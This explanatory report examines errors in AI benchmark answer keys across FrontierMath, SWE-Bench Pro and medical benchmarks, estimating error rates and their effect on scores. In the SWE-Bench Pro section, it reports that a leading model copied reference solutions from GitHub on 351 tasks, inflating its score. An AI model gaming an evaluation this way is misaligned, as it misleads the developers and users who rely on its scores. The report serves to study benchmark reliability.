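Comparing the same system's scores on both versions is a better test, though the available figures cover only Tier 4. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of AI agents that work together on mathematics, solved 23 of the 48 private problems in version 1. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch AI ran that test itself, without Google's developers seeing the problems. On version 2, the system scored 75.6%, or 31 of the 41 remaining private problems, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026),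 a consultancy's article that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard.

| System | Tier 4, version 1 | Tier 4, version 2 | Error rate implied by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting | 35.4% | 72.5% | 51% |

The last column assumes that each system solves the corrected problems at the same rate as the other problems. The version 1 score is then (1 − e) times the version 2 score, so e is one minus their ratio. Version 2 changed 38% of Tier 4 problems, which is close to the first estimate and below the second. Because Tier 4 has so few problems, both estimates have a sampling error of roughly ten percentage points.

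Removing seven problems explains only part of the rise. Even if the co-mathematician had failed all seven, removing them would have raised its score only from 48% to 56%. Reaching 76% took at least eight more correct answers, and Epoch AI had corrected only 12 problems in the tier. GPT-5.5 gained about 12 correct answers, which is more than a model that solves 72.5% of the tier should gain from 12 corrections. Variation between runs or a change of settings probably contributed to its gain. Still, increases this large are hard to get unless most of the corrections changed the grade.

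If the same is true of the lower tiers, the third row of the table is closer to the truth than the first, and few or none of the problems were both sound and out of reach in October 2025. Rerunning GPT-5 on version 2 would answer the question better than this arithmetic. Where a correction changed only the answer key, Epoch AI could regrade the saved answers from the old runs, as it did for the Tier 4 grader in January.

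### Similar rankings and much higher scores

*The Epoch Brief* reports that models rank similarly on version 2 and the old version. This is likely if the match rate is near zero, because the faulty problems then multiply every model's score by the same factor. A model that solves 80% of the sound problems stays ahead of one that solves 60%, but their version 1 scores would be about 46% and 35%. Chance could more easily reverse the order because the gap would be under 12 points instead of 20. On GPQA, some models may match wrong keys more often than others, so faulty questions could more easily change the order.

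Absolute claims were affected much more. Before the audit, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. If three quarters of version 2's changes affected grading, the model was solving about 74% of the sound problems in Tiers 1 to 3, though readers could reasonably have concluded from the published score that it failed half of these easier problems.

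In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led version 2 with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Digital Applied lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 87.7% on Tiers 1 to 3, effectively a tie. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a new record in September on an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks.

Claude Fable 5's scores correspond to about 37 misses among 285 private problems and 5 among 41. Almost any fault left in version 2 should be among those 42 misses, apart from faults in the corrected keys themselves. Specialists could feasibly check all 42. As of December 2026, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* showed no corrections since the release. This could be because the audit was thorough or because nobody has searched as hard since.

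### When the models being tested help to correct the test

Epoch AI describes the audit as AI-assisted. The Substack essay adds, again without a source, that GPT-5.5 found many of the errors. The kind of models tested on FrontierMath therefore helped determine what counts as a correct answer on it.

Human review corrects one of the problems this creates. If a model flags a sum in the written solution for starting at one instead of zero, a mathematician can often check the claim in minutes, while finding the same slip unaided might take days. Reviewers should therefore reject most of the false alarms, so the final list of errors deserves more trust than the raw flags.

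Human review of the flags is much less useful for finding errors that the models missed. To notice a wrong answer key, a model must either solve the problem or follow the written solution well enough to find the bad step. The problems where it can do neither are probably the hardest, and these matter most for comparing future models. But the share of problems found to be faulty rose from about a third in May to 42% in June, so the human reviewers may have found faults that the models hadn't flagged. The June count may also include less serious errors.

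When a model's answer matches a 20-digit integer in the key, that is normally strong evidence that the key is right, because two separate calculations have reached the same number. The evidence is much weaker if the key was corrected using a similar model's answer, because both models may have misread the problem in the same way. As with HLE's corrected keys, the human reviewers may then have accepted the misreading.

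If a tenth of the 135 corrections wrongly adopted an answer that models tend to share, models would get credit for wrong answers on about 4% of version 2's problems. That could not produce the gains of 28 and 37 points on Tier 4, but it would matter more now that the leading model has only 12 or 13 points left to gain. The blind check suggested for HLE's repaired questions would also test for these errors in FrontierMath.

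### Who could see the problems

OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, and the conflict-of-interest statement in the 2024 announcement says that it commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. Epoch AI reported with the GPT-5.4 results that, for version 1, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the rest. Digital Applied reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that several contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding or access.

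Training on the solutions would raise a model's score on both sound and faulty problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. On Tier 4, however, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those OpenAI couldn't. Neither difference is statistically significant, so they are weak evidence either way.

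Epoch AI could now use the wrong keys for a sharper test of whether a model had seen the answers, by searching its old transcripts for answers that match a key it later replaced. A model might match one by making the same mistake as the problem's writer, but a model that matched a dozen wrong 20-digit integers would almost certainly have seen the keys. Models from developers without access would provide a useful comparison.

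Keeping the problems private helps keep them out of training data, but it also stops outsiders from checking them for errors. Independent teams found many of the faults in MMLU and HLE, while FrontierMath's owner had to recheck the problems itself. In October 2026, Epoch AI extended this kind of checking to other organisations' tests when it announced Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to audit AI benchmarks and publish information about their quality (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

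Epoch AI has also built a test that needs no answer key. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes its 68 mathematical problems, which were unsolved as of August 2026. Models must submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The remaining risk is that a problem was mistranslated into Lean. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18, warning that errors may exist. Such an error could make a problem easier than the unsolved original, which would raise scores instead of lowering them.

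## SWE-Bench Pro: when the answer key is a set of software tests

SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks that the data company Scale AI released in 2025. An AI agent receives the code of a real software project and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. Its solution counts as correct if the changed code passes a set of hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. A wrong integer in FrontierMath's key mainly causes good answers to be rejected, but faulty tests can either reject code that works or accept code that doesn't. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, although the best models were passing 80% of them.

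### Tasks from the history of real projects

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the histories of 41 software projects. Each task uses two consecutive versions of a project, the newer of which resolved an issue. The agent starts from the older version. The new or changed tests in the newer version become the answer key, and the rest of the change is the reference solution, which averages 107 lines across four files. The agent's solution must pass both the new tests and older tests of features it should have left alone.

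The programmers who wrote these tests wanted to check their own change, so they had no reason to allow for other solutions. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent unfair failures by having people add a list of requirements to each task and, where relevant, the names of the functions the tests call. Reviewers also dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, but outsiders can audit only the 731 public ones, which come from 11 open-source projects.

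### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI had already found such faults in SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark that it gave up in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not ask for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmers fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

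OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI reviewed these 286 in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and inspecting the project's code. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final judgement, which was that 200 tasks were broken (27.4% of the benchmark).
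- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The engineers' fault categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, but this figure measures agreement about what is wrong with a task. The engineers and agents probably agreed more often about whether a task was broken, since "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task.

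| Kind of fault | What is wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They enforce details that the description doesn't specify | Working code fails |
| Underspecified description | It omits requirements that nobody could reasonably infer | Working code fails |
| Misleading description | It contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behaviour | Working code fails |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete code passes |

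The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading task description from OpenLibrary. The description specifies that table-of-contents entries begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

Tests can also require buggy behavior. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a project whose programmers had made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return "true", but the hidden test requires "false".

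### How models pass 80% when 30% is broken

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 219 tasks are broken and 512 are sound, a model that failed every broken task could score at most 70%, so the top model must have passed some of them. Its score of 80.3% is 587 tasks. If it solved every sound task, it must also have passed 75 broken ones, a match rate of about a third. If it failed 5% of the sound tasks, the match rate must have been 46%.

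Some of these passes come from low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. By their count of broken tasks, the best model must have passed at least 105 of them, so low-coverage tests could account for about two thirds of those passes. The agents chose low coverage in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. By their count, the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, so low-coverage tests could account for about half. The remaining passes must come from tasks with other faults.

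A model can pass a test that requires a detail missing from the task description by guessing, because the detail is often what most programmers would choose anyway. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models read the description and tests of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For 23% of the tasks, both models thought the tests would reject some reasonable solution. The 30 best public submissions passed 31% of those tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

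That 31% is close to the third that SWE-Bench Pro's scores require. It also puts the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified at about 84%. The average top submission loses about 25 points, 16 on flagged tasks and 9 on the others, so faulty tests explain most of the shortfall but not all.

Low pass rates could mean that the flagged tasks are harder. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the strict requirements, then regraded 2,186 failed solutions to flagged tasks, and 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% passed, so some of the 61% probably reflects easier tests rather than good solutions. The difference still suggests that many of the original failures were unfair.

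A model may also have seen the solution in training. One SWE-bench Verified task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on this task mentioned that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If all 31 were among the roughly 82 faulty tasks in that audit, its match rate on the faulty tasks was about 38%.

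On SWE-Bench Pro, agents with internet access could look up the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points of its score. A copied solution passes even the strictest tests, because the original programmers wrote those tests for that solution. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because models had copied solutions from project histories.

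### When wrong code passes

Low-coverage tests raise the scores of models that make mistakes, so a high score may overstate how many tasks a model has solved. They don't lower the error ceiling, since a perfect solution passes them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that low-coverage tests were the most common fault in 100 randomly chosen tasks. One task asks for a way to register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address.

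In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) estimated how many accepted solutions are wrong. They had an AI model write extra tests for parts of the code that the original tests didn't reach. The model then wrote plausible but wrong solutions that passed the existing tests, and added tests to reject them. In one task, a program has to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests use only passwords that are already text, so 25 solutions that skipped the conversion passed.

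The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 passing solutions from the 30 best systems on SWE-bench Verified. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of the new tests were too strict, and Yu and colleagues corrected them in 53 of the 500 tasks. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points. The drop over the whole benchmark would be smaller, because the sample included only tasks that at least one system had passed.

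The two kinds of error partly cancel out. If every solution that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests were correct, each top submission on SWE-bench Verified would gain 7 to 12 points. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores by about 15 points on average. The two studies may not have used exactly the same submissions, and neither correction is exact. Still, a raw score could be close to a model's true success rate even if the tests misgrade many individual tasks.

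### The 445 tasks that nobody reviewed closely

OpenAI reviewed in depth only the 286 tasks that its filter had flagged, and calculated its percentages as if the other 445 were sound. If 10% of those were broken, the overall share of broken tasks would rise by six percentage points. OpenAI could have estimated how many of the unflagged tasks were broken by reviewing a random sample of them, as described earlier for other benchmarks.

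Later studies covered all 731 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 35% for overly strict tests alone. On tasks that human audits had already classified, the judges caught 78% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound tasks. Correcting for those rates raises the estimate to 42%. But the sound tasks were clear cases from SWE-bench Verified, so the judges may wrongly flag a larger share of sound tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If that share is 15%, the corrected estimate is 32%.

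Scale AI's own revision shows how much a first screen can miss. Dan and colleagues ran two AI-assisted audits, which flagged 200 tasks (a separate list from OpenAI's), and 23 engineers spent 404 hours adjudicating the flags. A final review then covered the whole set. The team repaired 119 descriptions or other task files because the tests enforced unstated requirements, and 94 of those repairs came from the final review.

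The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. This overstates the error rate, because 247 of the changes concerned the grading setup, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests when only a few were relevant. Unstated requirements, contradictions and insufficient tests account for 190 tasks, or 26%.

### An automatic audit of 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues doubted that human reviewers could catch experts' hidden assumptions, so they built an AI agent, Auto Benchmark Audit, to look for them. It reads a task's instructions, software environment and grading method. It rates an issue as major if even an expert couldn't tell from the instructions what would pass, and as minor if an expert could work it out with some effort.

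An audit reported in May 2026 used an agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major issues, from 12 prominent benchmarks, and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting partly correct findings. For 25 major issues from SWE-bench Verified, where the agent could also read the models' attempts, the figures were 92% and 96%.

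The agent also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently fixed, or 17 counting partial matches. The 25.7% rate can't be applied to any particular benchmark, because rates for individual benchmarks range from zero to nearly 100%. The agent found major issues in 5 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, which is consistent with the lower estimates for GPQA, and in 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is within the range of the HLE audits.

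For SWE-Bench Pro, the result depends heavily on whether minor issues count:

| Source | What counts as a fault | Share of the 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Any of the four kinds, among flagged tasks only | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Any of the four kinds, among flagged tasks only | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that reject some reasonable solutions | 35% |
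| Dan and colleagues | Unstated requirements, contradictions or insufficient tests | 26% |
| Wang and colleagues | Major issues | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | Major or minor issues | 31% |

Most of these figures are near 30%, but they describe different sets of tasks. If a task omits a detail that a good programmer could infer, it is faulty under some of these definitions and only harder under others.

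### Scores after the repairs

The revised benchmark has 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of them (99.4%). Even if the 89 removed tasks had all been sound and the model had failed every one, its score would be 87%. At least one system has solved each remaining task. Some of the improvement over 80.3% may come from newer models, but individual repairs clearly mattered. In one task, the tests required an application's name without its ".app" ending, but the description didn't say so. No system had solved the task before Dan and colleagues added that detail, and afterwards all five systems they tested solved it.

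Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, a newer set of programming tasks. *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of DeepSWE's 113 task descriptions as underspecified. But in the paper's two detailed case studies, every audited solution passed the official tests, so the unclear descriptions didn't lower the models' scores.

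## Medical benchmarks: when qualified experts disagree

Physicians often can't check an answer the way a programmer can check a software test by running the code, and they disagree with each other fairly often. GPQA treated the rate at which experts agree with the key as an estimate of the error ceiling. That approach has limits for medical benchmarks, because two competent physicians can disagree about a question whose key is right, or agree on an answer that is wrong.

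### Why two physicians give different answers

Two physicians can read the same case notes, calculate the same risk score and get different numbers. One may have made a mistake, such as misreading a laboratory value. The notes may omit a fact that the score depends on. Or each physician may have followed a different rule that many colleagues accept.

All of this happens in MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient's notes and calculates one of 55 medical scores. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) describe a reference answer that probably rests on a haemoglobin value mistaken for albumin. Other notes follow a patient for weeks or months, but the question doesn't specify whether the score should describe the patient on arrival, at the worst point or at discharge. Practice is also divided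 on how to convert methadone doses into their morphine equivalent. For daily doses above 60 mg, the 2016 American guidance was to multiply by 12. The current guidance is to multiply by 4.7, but some states still seem to use the older rule. A patient taking 70 mg a day therefore scores either 840 or 329.

Changing the reference answer fixes an item only if the original answer was a slip. If the notes omit the date, the benchmark's builders have to add it, or tell models that they may answer "unknown" and make that the correct answer. If practice is divided, the question has to say which rule to apply, or the answer key has to accept both answers. Specifying a rule works in the methadone case, but not for a treatment decision that no guideline settles.

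### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two physicians review the same 100 AI answers and each accepts 80. They agree on accepting 70 and rejecting 10, so their raw agreement is 80%. Two people who each accepted 80% at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the physicians' agreement is only 12 percentage points above chance.

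Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. If each physician had accepted only 50 of the 100 answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and κ would have been 0.6.

Neither number is an error rate. The table compares two imaginary sets of 100 yes-or-no questions, half of them with "yes" as the right answer:

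| Situation | Wrong keys | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten keys follow an outdated rule that both physicians learned, and the physicians make no other mistakes | 10% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Every key is right, but each physician independently gets 10% of the questions wrong | 0% | 82% | 0.64 |

Someone who treated disagreement among experts as a sign of wrong answer keys would discard some items from the flawless benchmark and keep every item in the faulty one.

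### How often physicians agree on HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well AI models respond to health questions. The responses are free text, so the benchmark has no answer key and grades them against written criteria on matters such as emergency referrals. To test this grading, physicians judged whether particular responses met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one response with one of 34 criteria, and 94% of the cases had exactly two graders.

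The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, so they agreed in about 77.5%. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.37. For comparison, trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 found a kappa of 0.28 for diagnoses of major depression.

These figures also imply that agreement depended on the verdict. When one physician judged a criterion met, a second agreed about 85% of the time, but when one judged it unmet, the second agreed only about half the time. The average of the two rates is 68%. This probably explains why HealthBench reported agreement between physicians of only 55% to 75%, since a measure that weights both verdicts equally gives a lower figure than raw agreement.

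A few careless graders can't explain the disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and dropping the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Ordinary slips could still be common, but nobody can tell from these data, because no physician judged the same case twice. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who reread breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, reproduced their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. In another study, agreement on atypia among different pathologists was 48%. If the two studies are comparable, much of the apparent difference of opinion comes from individuals being inconsistent with themselves.

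HealthBench also has labels, which physicians agreed on in a separate process, for the kind of uncertainty in each conversation:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Disagreement was about twice as high when context was missing, while genuine medical ambiguity made almost no difference. If supplying the missing context cut disagreement in those cases from 28.0% to 13.2%, the rate across all these cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. That would be a worthwhile gain, but it assumes that the omissions cause the disagreement, and most of the disagreement would remain.

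The surprising result for medical ambiguity may be due to the task. Two physicians who prefer different treatments can still agree that a response acknowledges the uncertainty, and criteria about hedging had the lowest disagreement of the seven groups, at 19.2%. On a multiple-choice exam, the same two physicians would have to pick different options. The result therefore doesn't show that divided opinion is harmless in benchmarks that accept only one answer per question.

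### The audit of MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench has a single answer key, which GPT-4 helped to produce by extracting the relevant values from each patient's notes. Computer scripts then calculated the score. A model's answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of that score. Ye and colleagues audited the 1,047 test cases in two ways, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the first procedure, the model was given the notes, the question, the reference answer and the steps behind it, and looked up the scoring rule on the web. It examined each case five times, and the team counted a case as a likely error if at least four runs found a problem. This flagged 279 cases, or 26.6%. Some scripts also had errors; one counted a value twice when calculating the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness.

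In the second procedure, the team gave the model only the notes and the question and had it calculate the score. They accepted a new answer if at least four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and another was close. This produced answers for 887 cases. In 220 of them, the new answer differed from the key by more than 5%, and in another 66, the new answer was that the score could not be calculated. These 286 cases are 27.3% of the 1,047. The team calls this a minimum because the 160 cases without a consensus are probably harder and may contain further errors.

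The two totals are close, but they come from the same model. Suppose 20% of the keys are wrong, and Gemini also misunderstands a few scoring rules and so rejects another 7% that are right. Both procedures would then report 27%. Running the model five times doesn't help much, because the runs mostly repeat the same misunderstanding. By Zhang and Martinez's formula for repeated judgements, five from one model were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.7 independent ones on their main test. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that voting among runs can't catch a mistake the runs share.

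The physicians' checks are better evidence, though there were few of them. One physician read the model's criticism of seven flagged cases in his own field and agreed with all seven. Three physicians then recalculated 50 cases in which the original and new answers differed greatly, with one physician assigned to each case. In most cases, the physician saw neither answer. The new answer matched the physician's in 37 cases (74%) and the original in 10 (20%).

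If the original key is right in 20% of all 286 flagged cases, about 229 keys are wrong, or 22% of the benchmark. With sampling error in the 50 cases, the range is roughly 18% to 24%. The true figure could be lower, because the physicians saw the largest discrepancies, and smaller ones may more often be false alarms. It could also be higher, because no physician recalculated any of the 761 cases that the second procedure didn't flag. So 27% is a reasonable estimate but not a firm minimum. Ye and colleagues mention that another team, after a clinician review, had recommended removing only 10.3% of the test cases.

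Even the lower estimates are high enough to affect model scores. Four leading models of February 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 cases with the original key, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the revised one. If all 286 disputed keys were wrong and models never matched them, the highest possible score on the 887 cases would be 68%, which the best models had already reached. Some of the gain with the revised key may only mean that leading models tend to agree with Gemini.

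### The audit of 612 exam questions

The medical exam questions that people wrote for human candidates have fewer apparent faults. After the twelve models in *From Small to Large* answered their 3,076 questions, another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited 612 of the answer keys. It saw the questions in shuffled order, without any other model's answers, and chose its own answer before rating each key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined the 136 keys that Claude had flagged and upheld 125 of the flags.

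| Group of questions | Audited | Flags that stood | Wrong or outdated key | Equally defensible alternative | Ambiguous or flawed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models solved | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 125 flags, only 25 are for official answers that are wrong or out of date. The other 100 are for questions that are ambiguous or flawed, or that have another answer as good as the official one.

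Many of the questions that every model missed come from PubMedQA, which asks whether the abstract of a medical study supports a claim, with the options "yes", "no" and "maybe". One asks whether counting a woman's ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of IVF better than her age and hormone level do. The correct answer is listed as "maybe", but all twelve models answered "yes". An expert can understand the abstract and still not know how strong a finding has to be for a "yes". *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) calls this vagueness, meaning that the instructions don't define the boundary between answers, and distinguishes it from ambiguity, where the instructions contain too little information to settle on one interpretation. PubMedQA's best score has risen only from 81.2%, set by GPT-4 in 2023, to 81.6% in three years, and vague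 questions may be part of the reason.

Removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking a tie between DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro. Both had scored 86.8%, and they rose to 89.9% and 89.6% respectively. These figures imply that Flash had matched the answer key on 19 of the removed questions (15%) and Pro on 28 (22%). If the flagged questions are the only faulty ones, the error rate is 4.1%, and a model that answered all the others correctly and matched the key on the flagged ones at similar rates would score nearly 97%. The best model scored 88.3% on the full set, so most of its lost marks were on questions that the audit did not flag.

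There may be more faulty questions, however. The audit found none in a sample of 60 from the 1,448 questions that every model solved, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 6% among them. The audit did not sample the remaining 1,076 questions, on which the four leading models agreed but some of the twelve models failed.

The flags may be wrong, because no clinician has adjudicated them. Every model missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same rejected answer. Of those 94 questions, 59 remained flagged, and on 45 of the 59 the AI reviewer chose the same answer as the models. The models may have been right, or the reviewer may have made the same mistake, since models sometimes all give the same wrong answer. Telling the reviewer to defend the answer key should remove some false alarms, but it can't supply medical knowledge that the reviewer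 lacks. The study's only outside expert was a veterinarian who checked the grading of 50 free-text answers for a different experiment and happened to flag two answer keys. The study released all the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

### Accepting more than one answer

If most of those flags are right, correcting the keys would leave most of the faults unfixed. Guerdan and colleagues propose that evaluators record a valid response set for each item, containing every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation, and accept any answer in the set. They show in simulated data that grading against a single answer underestimates performance, and that the underestimate grows with the share of items that have several valid answers.

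Finding every valid answer to every item would take a lot of work, so they also suggest ways to bound the score. Suppose a model matches the key on 85 of 100 questions, and a random check suggests that ten of the 100 have more than one valid answer. If the official answers are all valid, the model's true score is between 85% and 95%, because up to ten of its 15 misses could be acceptable answers. If the evaluator knows which ten questions they are, and the model matched the key on six of them, at most four of its misses could be acceptable, so the range narrows to between 85% and 89%.

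Answer sets also raise the error ceiling. If the sets are complete, a perfect model is always marked correct on items with several valid answers, so those items no longer count towards the error rate. In the audit of exam questions, the ceiling would be 95.9% if models never matched the key on flagged questions. Accepting the 37 equally defensible alternatives would raise it to 97.1%. If answer sets could also fix the 63 ambiguous or flawed questions, it would reach 99.2%, leaving only the 25 wrong or outdated keys to correct. Some of the 63 probably need rewriting, though, because a list of answers can't fix a question that refers to a missing picture.

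One objection to generous answer sets is that they excuse real mistakes. If the set for the methadone question contains both 840 and 329, a model that has learned only the superseded rule gets full marks. Larger sets also help a model that guesses, because accepting two of four options instead of one doubles its chance of success. And if one physician's approval is enough to admit an answer, the sets grow with the size of the panel. If each of ten physicians independently has a 5% chance of approving a particular bad answer, the chance that at least one approves it is about 40%.

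One reply is to require more than one vote. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study how to check AI graders against human ratings when several ratings may be right. They ask raters to select every option they consider reasonable, and count an option only if a minimum share of raters selected it. If that share is one half, at least five of the ten physicians would have to make the same slip for it to count. This would happen less than once in ten thousand times if their slips were independent. Their statistical model also separates the options a careful rater would consistently endorse from those the rater selects or overlooks through inattention.

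Asking raters for all reasonable options can also reveal ambiguity that ordinary voting hides. Suppose ten physicians all think that two treatments are acceptable, but each slightly prefers the first. If they must choose one, all ten choose the first, and the second looks like a mistake. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single choices are not enough to recover which options raters found acceptable, even if raters make no errors, unless every possible combination has an option of its own, such as "both".

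The threshold only partly resolves the objection, because it does little against a mistake that most of the panel shares and can exclude a correct answer that only one specialist recognises. A majority vote can exclude correct answers in the same way in audits of Humanity's Last Exam. Choosing a threshold also means judging whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or to reject a correct one. An evaluator might reasonably require near-unanimity before accepting a second answer to a question about a drug dose, but only half the panel for a question about how to phrase advice.

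A threshold also requires more physicians per case than most benchmarks use. With two per case, as in most of HealthBench, one physician's mistake can give a bad answer 50% support. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of an AI grader more than any other change they tested.
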